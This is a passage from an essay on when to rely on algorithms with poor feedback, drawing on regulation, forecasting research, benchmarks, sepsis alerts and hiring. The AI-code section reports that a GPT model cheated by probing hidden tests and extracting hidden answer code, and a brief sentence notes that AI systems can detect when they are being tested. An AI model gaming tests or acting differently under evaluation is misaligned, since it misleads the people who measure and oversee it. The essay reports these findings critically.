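The EU's AI Act deals with some of these matters for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many that decide on benefits, credit or jobs. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Article 26 requires institutions that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the institutions have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities. Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

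These duties have not yet begun. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Act requires overseers with authority and a duty to suspend a system's use, but leaves institutions to decide how many errors should lead to suspension and what to do instead. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, which may help them appeal, but the right to appeal has to come from other laws. The Act also doesn't give institutions a general duty to reopen past decisions when they find a fault. It might not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written by people, and dividing a year's income by 26 is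 such a rule. An institution that wants to avoid a similar failure should also take precautions with automated systems that the law doesn't call AI.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software but not how doctors use it. Congress has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let a health professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's revised guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) also relaxes enforcement for some programs that give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

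The exemption makes the doctor responsible for catching mistakes. This is reasonable if she has time to check the recommendation against the patient's records. But in the trials with planted errors, doctors often accepted wrong advice even with the case in front of them. The FDA's test is whether the software allows an independent review, so a hospital would have to find out for itself whether its doctors do one.

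After launch, manufacturers of software that the FDA does regulate as a device must report certain malfunctions, as well as deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to. They can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance, which lets them correct a foreseen problem without a new application. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance that encourages makers of AI devices to plan how they will monitor performance, and that September it asked for public comment on how to measure it in practice. But guidance is not binding, and no general rule requires every manufacturer to keep measuring its device's error rate. Manufacturers can report a harm only if someone connects it with the software. If a program misses a tumour and the radiologist does too, the hospital may record an ordinary missed diagnosis, and the manufacturer won't know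 there was an error to report.

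## When to rely on an algorithm without good feedback

The four conditions for relying on an algorithm may be too strict. Clinical psychologists, loan officers and judges seldom learn how their decisions turned out, so requiring fast, reliable feedback would keep algorithms out of their work. Yet formulas have outperformed people most clearly in this kind of work.

The psychologist Paul Meehl made this argument in 1954. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well people, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and propensity for violence. As Kahneman and Klein recount, the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Meehl thought that clinicians did badly partly because they neglected base rates. Suppose 3 in 100 patients on a ward attempt suicide,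 and one patient shows a sign that is twice as common among patients who attempt suicide as among those who don't. His risk is about 6 in 100, but a clinician who has just had a distressing conversation with him may put it far higher.

Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later compared two ways of combining facts about a person to make a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the case over and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. The mechanical method uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation. Across 136 studies, the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate.

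*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage of the mechanical method at about 10 per cent. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, the formula did better in 63 of the 136 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. The advantage is modest, but even when the two do equally well, the formula is the better choice if it costs less than the clinician's time.

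### Why formulas win

Kahneman and Klein argue that people do much worse than formulas when the available cues are only weakly related to the outcome, as in most of these studies. The formulas were often wrong too, but less often than people. In the studies, clinicians weren't found to miss a strong cue that a formula had used, because people usually find strong cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback. Kahneman and Klein therefore reject the conclusion that people are simply bad at judgment.

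Consistency matters a great deal when cues are weak. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The profiles came from 861 patients whose diagnoses were known. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that used the test's 11 scales to imitate the clinician's judgments, then compared the two on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It contained no knowledge beyond the clinician's, but unlike the clinician, it always gave the same answer for the same profile.

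The size of this effect depends on how much of a person's judgment is noise. If the noise is unrelated to the truth, then

accuracy of the judgments = accuracy of the underlying policy × √(consistent share of the variation),

where accuracy means the correlation with the truth. A clinician whose policy would achieve a correlation of 0.40, but half of whose variation is noise, achieves only 0.40 × √0.5 = 0.28. A formula that copied her policy perfectly would recover the full 0.40.

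Formulas are also better at finding weak cues. Imagine that 5 per cent of a bank's borrowers default, but 7 per cent of those who moved house in the past year do. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting this difference takes the outcomes of about 820 loans to recent movers. A loan officer who made 30 such loans a month would need more than two years, whereas a bank with records of 100,000 loans, a tenth of them to recent movers, already has more than enough.

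Kahneman and Klein think that formulas also clearly outperform people at the other extreme, where the cues are so good that people make almost no mistakes. The few mistakes people still make are lapses of attention. Their example is the automatic trains in airports. If human drivers stopped a train correctly 9,999 times in 10,000, a line with 500 stops a day would still have a bad stop about every 20 days.

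A formula's consistency doesn't help when there are no valid cues. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in 2005 that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible. Poor human performance therefore justifies using a formula only if someone has also shown that the formula does better than chance.

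### The feedback that users never saw

Showing that a formula beats clinicians requires known outcomes to check both against. Goldberg had an independent diagnosis for every patient, and the other studies had outcomes too. So there was plenty of feedback, even though none of it reached the clinicians in their daily work.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to require that every user get feedback, but we can still require that someone does. A doctor can reasonably follow a formula without ever learning what happened to her patients if others have tested it on enough similar patients.

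A formula still has to be tested against the right outcomes. Kahneman and Klein include the length of psychiatric hospitalisation among the tasks on which formulas won by a wide margin. Doctors partly decide how long a patient stays, so a formula may predict this well by reproducing their habits, without showing who needed to be in hospital. The 136 studies also don't show how well an untested formula works, so a vendor isn't justified in claiming that its product probably does at least as well as clinicians because 94 per cent of the tested ones did.

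Past tests can replace live feedback only while new cases resemble the ones tested. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* gives the example of face recognition software that measures the distances between eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. The software may have an excellent record, but that record is little evidence that it will work on people in surgical masks. Durán, a philosopher, calls such evidence conditionally reliable, meaning that it supports using the algorithm in a new setting only if the methods behind it work there too.

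An institution can record which kinds of case the test included and send any others to a person. This would catch the masks, but it would miss a change in how the same inputs relate to outcomes, as input monitors also do. Test results should therefore expire, and sooner for card fraud than for the strength of steel beams. Some AI systems can also detect when they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

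### Compared with what?

Meehl's argument is also a reason to judge an algorithm by whether it does better than whatever the institution would otherwise do. The answer can depend on how bad each kind of mistake is.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients with head injuries are bleeding inside the skull. Nurses who decide which patients to scan first miss 15 of the 50 and raise 100 false alarms. A program misses 10 and raises 180. The nurses make fewer mistakes in total, 115 compared with the program's 190. But the program has 5 fewer misses and 80 more false alarms, so it does better if a miss is more than 16 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems likely here.

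Many institutions cannot make this comparison because they never measured how well the nurses did, only the program. If outcome data is missing, it is missing for both, so the lack of feedback is not by itself a reason to prefer people. It may even be a reason to prefer a well-tested program, because people need feedback more.

Even when people and an algorithm have the same average error rate, two differences favour people. First, nurses in 200 hospitals make different mistakes, whereas a fault in a program that all 200 use affects them all at once. Second, a physician may realise that a patient fits no familiar category and deliberately search for the diagnosis, while a formula produces its usual kind of answer. Kahneman and Klein describe this ability to recognise an abnormal case as a mark of real expertise.

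The comparison can also be too lenient, because a formula can predict better than the alternative and still not be accurate enough for its intended use. If 65 of every 100 people a formula labels dangerous really are dangerous, and the figure for clinicians is 60, the formula is the better predictor. But anyone who detains people based on the formula will still be wrong about 35 of every 100 they detain.

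### Rare but serious errors

The opposite objection is that the conditions are too weak, because an algorithm can have an excellent record and still not deserve to be relied on. The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised this problem against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is usually right. He argued that people should also consider how bad the errors are. A single outrageous mistake may be a reason to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. He called such mistakes statistically insignificant but serious errors.

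Durán illustrates this with the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the format the guidance software used to store it, which couldn't hold anything above 32,767. The rocket left its course, and about 37 seconds after launch it broke up and self-destructed. Engineers had reused the software from the Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. Further Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed the fault, because that rocket flew differently.

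Humphreys's point is partly about cost. A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses and costs 100 million euros adds an average of 10,000 euros to the cost of each use, but accuracy is still 99.99 per cent, so an institution should weigh errors by severity. It also can't rule out a very rare error by testing. By the rule of three, even 10,000 uses without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000.

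An error can also cast doubt on an algorithm's earlier successes. If a face recognition program has correctly identified hundreds of suspects but then names someone who looks nothing like the person in the picture, the police have reason to wonder how it got the others right. It may have been relying on something that happened to correlate with the right answer.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) defends reliabilism against this with a theory he calls computational reliabilism. The theory allows people to believe an algorithm's output without understanding its inner workings, as long as the system is right most of the time and its makers and users built and maintained it according to certain "reliability indicators". The three groups of indicators are technical performance, such as accuracy and robustness; sound use of scientific concepts and theories; and scrutiny by others, for example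 through clinical trials and attempts to replicate results.

A high success rate is thus only one indicator of reliability. Durán illustrates this with a program that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, published in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used over 1,850 identity photographs, including about 1,120 of people without convictions, and the program achieved an AUROC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original program had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. But Durán concludes that it was unreliable despite its high AUROC, because it contained no theory of crime and nothing connected facial traits to the causes of crime.

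He describes the result as classifying about 95 per cent of faces correctly, although an AUROC measures how well a program ranks faces. Even a program that correctly classified 95 per cent of criminals and 95 per cent of non-criminals would be useless to the police. If 1 in 100 people in a crowd were criminals, only about 16 per cent of the people it flagged would be criminals.

When a serious error occurs, Durán wants people to trace it to an indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. In another of his cases, an American system called NarxCare flagged a patient as a likely drug abuser because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. The system lacked an indicator to check who the drugs were for. Once users find the cause, they can repair the system or restrict its use.

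Some errors may come from a random malfunction, which Durán calls epistemic bad luck. He proposes running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic. An error that doesn't recur may still be systematic. For example, a language model that gives a dangerous answer to a question in 10 per cent of runs has an 81 per cent chance of giving none in two further runs.

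Humphreys and Durán agree that a success rate is not enough. Looking for an error's cause, as Durán proposes, is more useful than dropping every algorithm that makes one terrible error. But he relies on the relevant community to recognise which errors are serious, and that community may have reasons to ignore them. During Robodebt, Human Services treated a ruling against its whole method as if it only corrected one file. An institution that applies Durán's theory should have someone outside the project decide whether an error was just bad luck.

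A project team can also look for serious errors before they happen by running a premortem, an exercise that Klein developed and that he and Kahneman recommend. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. The exercise is based on research suggesting that people think of more criticisms when they treat a failure as certain. Like the oracle test for proxies, it takes little time but depends on the team's imagination.

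### When accuracy makes people careless

An algorithm's good record can also make people worse at overseeing it. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, is about people who oversee reliable machines and become complacent or too hesitant to contradict them. Because errors are rare, overseers get little practice at finding them and have little reason to expect one.

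Suppose a program is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and a doctor working alone is wrong in 1 per cent. If the doctor catches four out of five of the program's errors, together they are wrong in 0.4 per cent of cases, and the hospital has good reason to introduce the program. If months of correct answers make her less careful and she catches only one in five, together they are wrong in 1.6 per cent, and patients would be better off with the doctor alone.

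Zerilli and colleagues therefore argue that, special circumstances aside, institutions should use an algorithm in high-stakes or safety-critical decisions only if it is significantly better than humans at the specific task. Such an algorithm would improve on human decisions even if its overseer caught none of its mistakes.

Requiring an algorithm to beat the alternative by a large margin, rather than simply beat it, can cause harm. If doctors miss 100 of 1,000 cancers and a program working alone would miss 80, a hospital that waits for a bigger improvement leaves 20 more patients undiagnosed. High stakes alone do not justify a large margin, because they make the doctors' mistakes worse too. A large margin is justified when the figures are uncertain, or when the plan depends on a person catching errors she may well overlook.

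### Should anyone be making the prediction?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan object to using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, or what they will do, and then making decisions about them based on those predictions. They call this predictive optimisation. Scoring defendants' risk of reoffending is an example.

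They list seven shortcomings. Three have come up in earlier sections: an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, the records may contain the wrong outcome, and the people an algorithm judges may differ from those in its training data. The other four are that social outcomes are hard to predict, that technical fixes do not remove differences in performance between groups, that people change their behaviour to suit the algorithm, and that giving people a proper chance to contest decisions uses up much of the money automation was meant to save. They examined eight consequential uses and found that these criticisms applied to each one and that redesign would not easily avoid them. They think developers should have to show that such a system does no harm.

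Meehl's findings suggest a reason to use an algorithm even without good feedback. A judge without a risk score will still guess who is dangerous, and her guesses have most of the same faults, which nobody has measured. This is a good reason if somebody has to predict, but often nobody does. A university with 100 places on a tutoring scheme could predict which students will drop out, but it could also admit whoever asks or hold a lottery. It should compare the algorithm with those options as well as with a tutor's guesses.

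### What to do when a condition fails

An institution that lacks good feedback can sometimes get it before launch. If it can't, it can limit the harm from errors it won't see. It has five main options.

| Option | What it supplies | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The error rate on current cases | Delay, and no evidence of how people will use the advice |
| Randomised trial | The effect on the people concerned | Many cases, and some people miss the better option |
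| Reversible decisions only | Smaller losses from each error | The benefits in decisions that cannot be undone |
| Second independent judgment | A chance to catch errors in time | Extra work and more false alarms |
| Refusal | Protection from the algorithm's faults | Whatever the algorithm would have improved |

In silent running, the algorithm processes real cases as they arrive, but the people making the decisions don't see its output. Nobody acts on its predictions, so they can't affect the outcomes.

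In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues tested a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUROC had been 0.90 in development but was 0.50 on new patients, so a hospital that had launched it based on the first figure would have given doctors predictions no better than guesses. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all shifted. They corrected the model before clinicians saw its predictions, and its AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

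Running an algorithm silently, without acting on its output, does not reveal outcomes that current practice leaves unrecorded. To learn whether the applicants it refuses would repay, a lender would still need to approve some of them at random.

Only a randomised trial can show whether people decide better with the advice than without it. If a hospital expects the algorithm to cut deaths from 4 to 3 per cent, the trial needs about 4,200 patients in each group, with the same tolerance for error as in the earlier calculations. At 50 patients a week across both groups, recruitment would take more than three years. Silent running usually comes first because it can show that a model is useless with far fewer cases and without affecting anyone's care.

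If good outcome data will never exist, the institution can limit the algorithm to decisions that can be undone. A bank might let a program hold a suspicious payment for an hour but not close the account. If the hold was a mistake, the customer will soon complain, which also provides some feedback. But this safeguard works only if someone reverses a mistake before it does lasting harm. The Australian government eventually refunded people's Robodebt payments, but some of them had gone without the money for years.

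A second judgment helps to the extent that its errors differ from the algorithm's. Suppose a program and a radiologist each miss 10 per cent of tumours. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 per cent. If the radiologist misses half of the tumours that the program misses, because some are hard for anyone to see, both will miss 5 per cent. She should record her opinion before she sees the program's, since otherwise she may adopt it. The hospital must also follow up whenever either of them sees a tumour. If each raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy patients, independently of the other, the hospital will recall 19 per cent of them.

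Refusing to use an algorithm is the right choice when an undetected error could do severe and irreversible harm and none of the other options would reveal or contain the error. Someone still has to make the decision without it. For example, a hospital that rejects an algorithm for predicting which comatose patients will recover goes back to its doctors' predictions, which can be just as self-fulfilling.

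## The conditions applied to weather forecasts, code, sepsis alerts, hiring and health advice

Weather forecasters find out within days how good a forecast was, while someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may never find out whether its advice was right. AI-written code, hospital alerts and hiring software fall in between. How much people should rely on each depends on who can see the mistakes, how soon feedback comes, whether it measures the right outcome, and who can act on it.

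### Weather forecasts

If Leeds is forecast to reach 31 degrees on Thursday, a thermometer will show that day whether the forecast was right. Anyone in Leeds can notice a large error, and a weather service can compare forecasts with measurements in thousands of places every day. The forecast doesn't change the weather, so it doesn't distort the recorded outcomes in the way that treating a patient or rejecting an applicant can.

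The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI model called AIFS alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. AIFS did well at first, but then began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF (2026) calls "rain pox". An update to the physics-based model had changed the soil-moisture data that AIFS uses to start its forecasts, and AIFS had learned a physically false link between soil moisture and rain. ECMWF corrected the data and retrained AIFS to give soil moisture less weight, which also improved its scores slightly. The fault was easy to see on a map, and ECMWF could both find and repair it.

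Errors in probabilities are harder to see, because one day's weather can't show that a 30 per cent chance of a heatwave was wrong. Forecasters therefore use scores that reward honest probabilities. One of these, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 30 per cent, a forecaster who says so will average 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while a forecaster who says either 10 or 50 per cent will average 0.25.

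In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) used this score to test forecasts of extreme heat. They compared two of Google's AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which produces many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The forecasts covered land temperatures around the world in 2022. A temperature counted as a record if it was higher than any from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. The researchers also tested a statistically corrected version of the ensemble, because weather services usually correct the raw output before publishing it.

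| Forecast | Brier score for records, improvement on raw ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records that occurred for every 100 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | – | 39–45% | 148 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% | 94–96 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% | 97 |

The first and last columns cover forecasts three days ahead, and the middle one covers forecasts up to five days ahead. The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models, but only because it predicted too many. Counting missed records is therefore a poor test on its own, since someone who predicted a record every day would never miss one. On the Brier score, the AI models beat the corrected ensemble by about 8 and 12 per cent, a smaller lead than they had over the raw ensemble.

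Earlier studies found that AI models were worse than physics-based ones at predicting records. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to the type of forecast those studies compared. Developers often train AI models to give a single forecast that minimizes the average squared error, which means predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 40 degrees, and there is a three-in-four chance of 36 degrees tomorrow and a one-in-four chance of 42. The average is 37.5, so the model would forecast no record even if it had estimated the probabilities perfectly. A single run of a physics-based model would give either 36 or 42, so it would sometimes predict the record correctly. *Beyond the record* (2026), which also tests probabilistic AI forecasts, likewise disputes the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

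The number of independent tests in one year of data is far smaller than the number of records broken, because a single heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring points on the map. The study also covers only heat. ECMWF warns that AIFS, whose grid points are about 28 kilometres apart, cannot represent the peak of a smaller extreme, such as a local cloudburst or the strongest winds around a tropical cyclone.

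People can reasonably follow AI weather forecasts by default for everyday plans. They can also act on the forecasts' probabilities of extreme heat, which have proved close to the actual frequencies. A city that must decide on Monday whether to open cooling centres on Thursday can weigh a 30 per cent chance of extreme heat against the cost of opening them. For small-scale, violent weather, the city should also consult high-resolution physics-based forecasts and local forecasters.

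### AI-written code

A programmer can run a thousand tests on AI-written code within minutes and fix whatever fails. No other use in this comparison gives faster feedback, so how far to rely on the code depends mostly on the quality of the tests.

SWE-bench Verified, for two years a standard measure of AI coding ability, shows how hard it is to write good tests. Its 500 problems come from open-source Python projects. An AI model gets a bug description and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems and removed the faulty ones.

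OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. Another 5.1 per cent had other faults.

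The auditors chose problems that a model had trouble with, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is lower. But the 82 faulty problems they found alone make up 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed those 82 and solved the rest would score about 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9. Developers comparing top models on this benchmark were therefore partly comparing how well the models guessed what the tests required.

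OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory, because its training data had included them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them mentioned a later version of the software that introduced the parameter the tests required. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that one and found problems there too. The company explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can be too strict for anyone who solves the problem differently.

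Tests can also pass code that should fail, especially if the AI looks for ways to beat them. The research organisation METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

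The time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. It was 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when METR excluded the attempts with cheating. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It could calculate all three only because it had looked for cheating. A company that recorded just the test results would have got the highest figure and had no reason to doubt it. Even the lowest figure depends on METR having caught most of the cheating.

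Good tests also miss problems that nobody wrote a test for. METR (2026) reported in March that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after criticism. Newer agents that can revise after a reviewer's feedback may therefore well do better.

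Security is the most dangerous of these gaps. A program that unpacks uploaded files may handle every ordinary file correctly and still let an attacker's file overwrite the server's data. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do and never mentioned security. The researchers tested whether each program worked, and attacked it to see whether it had the flaw. Six leading AI agents wrote working code in 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1 per cent. These figures imply that, for every agent, at least 65 per cent of the programs that passed the functional tests failed the security tests.

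Wu and colleagues chose projects in which human developers had already made a serious security mistake, and favoured the harder ones, so their results don't show that two-thirds of all AI-written code is insecure or that AI is worse than people. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model helped write the tests and was one of the six agents, though it ranked in the middle. Results on other tasks look much better. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code produced working code in 94.2 per cent of attempts at 48 tasks and secure code in 87.1 per cent. When the researchers also asked for security, the secure share rose to 91.2 per cent but the working share fell to 88.8 per cent.

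Poor maintainability takes longer to show. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that AI agents often write new code for something the project can already do. If both versions contain the same bug, a developer may later fix the original and overlook the copy. Human reviewers in the study tended to react neutrally or positively to such changes, so the duplicates accumulated. A different programmer may have to deal with the resulting problems two years later.

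A developer can rely on AI-written code to do what her tests check if the AI could neither see nor change those tests. Those tests are enough for a script that renames copies of her holiday photos. Code that handles passwords, payments or input from strangers also needs tests that simulate attacks, and review by someone who knows the rest of the project.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals use software that scores every patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. Most cases develop within hours or days, so the feedback is fairly quick, but its quality is a bigger problem than its speed.

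Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) summarises an independent validation from 2021. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At one alert threshold, it caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

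One of the model's inputs was whether the patient was getting antibiotics. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert at that point adds little to what she knows. When other researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version did better than the old one at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 74 and 87 of every 100 flagged patients did not have sepsis. Staff who responded to every alert would assess 21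 to 35 alerts to find one case that developed within the next 12 hours.

The 60 per cent figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so the model gave warning of only about 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of the cases there.

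A hospital cannot rely on another hospital's alert threshold. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients.

Each of these figures also depends on the definition of sepsis, which doctors disagree about. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently for nearly six months in a Massachusetts health system, covering 198,494 patient visits, and checked its scores against three established definitions.

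| Definition | Main purpose | Visits that count as sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health statistics | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

The patients and scores were the same in every row, so a hospital or vendor could report an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 just by choosing a definition. An independent panel of doctors could review a sample of patients' notes instead, but this is slow, and the doctors would still need to agree on borderline cases.

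Treatment makes it even harder to tell whether a patient had sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient is recorded as having sepsis only if staff took samples to test for infection and gave antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient with mild organ trouble from another cause, the alert may count as correct. If it prompts her to treat a real infection so early that the patient's organs never fail, it counts as a false alarm. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated doesn't count as a missed case. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version launched, which suggests that the alerts didn't create many extra cases, but all four systems had already been using the old version's alerts.

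Neither study could measure whether fewer patients died, which would be the most useful outcome. Results for other alert systems are encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis flag combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which sepsis alerts were associated with a 19 per cent lower risk of death.

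But an alert can lower the recorded death rate without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital records 800 sepsis cases a year and 100 of these patients die, a rate of 12.5 per cent. An alert then leads doctors to diagnose another 200 patients with mild sepsis who would have recovered anyway. The hospital now records 100 deaths in 1,000 cases, a rate of 10 per cent. Dutta and colleagues raise this possibility about a before-and-after study of Epic's first model, in which the odds of death fell by 44 per cent. A trial can avoid this problem by counting deaths among all the patients in each group, whether or not anyone diagnosed sepsis.

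Corrections have been slow to reach patients. According to Wong and colleagues, over 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, nearly three years after Epic released a better one. For now, a hospital that has tested the second version locally and has enough nurses to respond has good reason to use it to prompt a nurse to examine the patient again. A low score is not a good reason to assume that a patient who worries staff is safe, and an alert alone is not a good reason to start treatment.

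### Hiring

An employer can't see how the applicants it rejects would have performed, and it needs months to judge the ones it hires. Suppose a firm hires 60 people a year using screening software and rates each of them after 12 months. It needs about 150 ratings, by the sample-size formula used earlier, to tell whether the share of good hires has risen from 50 to 60 per cent. Collecting them takes two and a half years of hiring plus another year for the last ratings, and by then the jobs, the applicants and the software will probably have changed.

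*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020), by the economist Bo Cowgill, reports a field experiment that avoids part of this problem. Cowgill trained a model on a company's past applications for white-collar jobs and used it to score new applicants. Those whom the model favoured entered a lottery. The winners automatically got an interview, and recruiters screened everyone else as usual. The interviewers didn't know whether the lottery or a recruiter had selected a candidate.

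This gave the company data on how people its recruiters would have turned away turned out. The candidates the model chose were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and 18 per cent more likely to accept it. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came largely from unconventional applicants, such as those from less prestigious universities or without a personal referral.

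Cowgill argues that the model could learn about unconventional applicants because the recruiters had been inconsistent. They had usually rejected these applicants but had let some through, so the company's files contained a few outcomes. If the recruiters had rejected all of them, the model would probably have copied the prejudice. The result is therefore weak evidence about software trained on a stricter employer's files. The lottery also included only applicants with high scores from the model, so it could not be used to estimate how many good applicants the model had scored too low.

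Some hiring mistakes are much easier to find because an auditor can detect them without knowing how anyone performed on the job. If she changes only the name on a CV, the score should stay the same. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan ran this test on three openly available language models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of the comparisons, and names associated with women in only 11 per cent. The study did not test a commercial hiring product, but an employer could run the same test on its own software in an afternoon.

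Few employers publish anything of the kind. New York City has required annual bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the rule covers their software, so outsiders can't tell how many of those without a posted report broke it. The required audits only compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so a program that picked applicants at random would do very well.

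Until an employer has run something like Cowgill's lottery, it has little basis for letting software reject people. It can reasonably use the software's scores to choose additional applicants to interview whom its recruiters would have overlooked. Each interview produces an outcome within weeks, and a bad recommendation wastes an hour. The employer should also interview a few low-scoring applicants at random to check whether the software was wrong about them.

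### Health advice from chatbots

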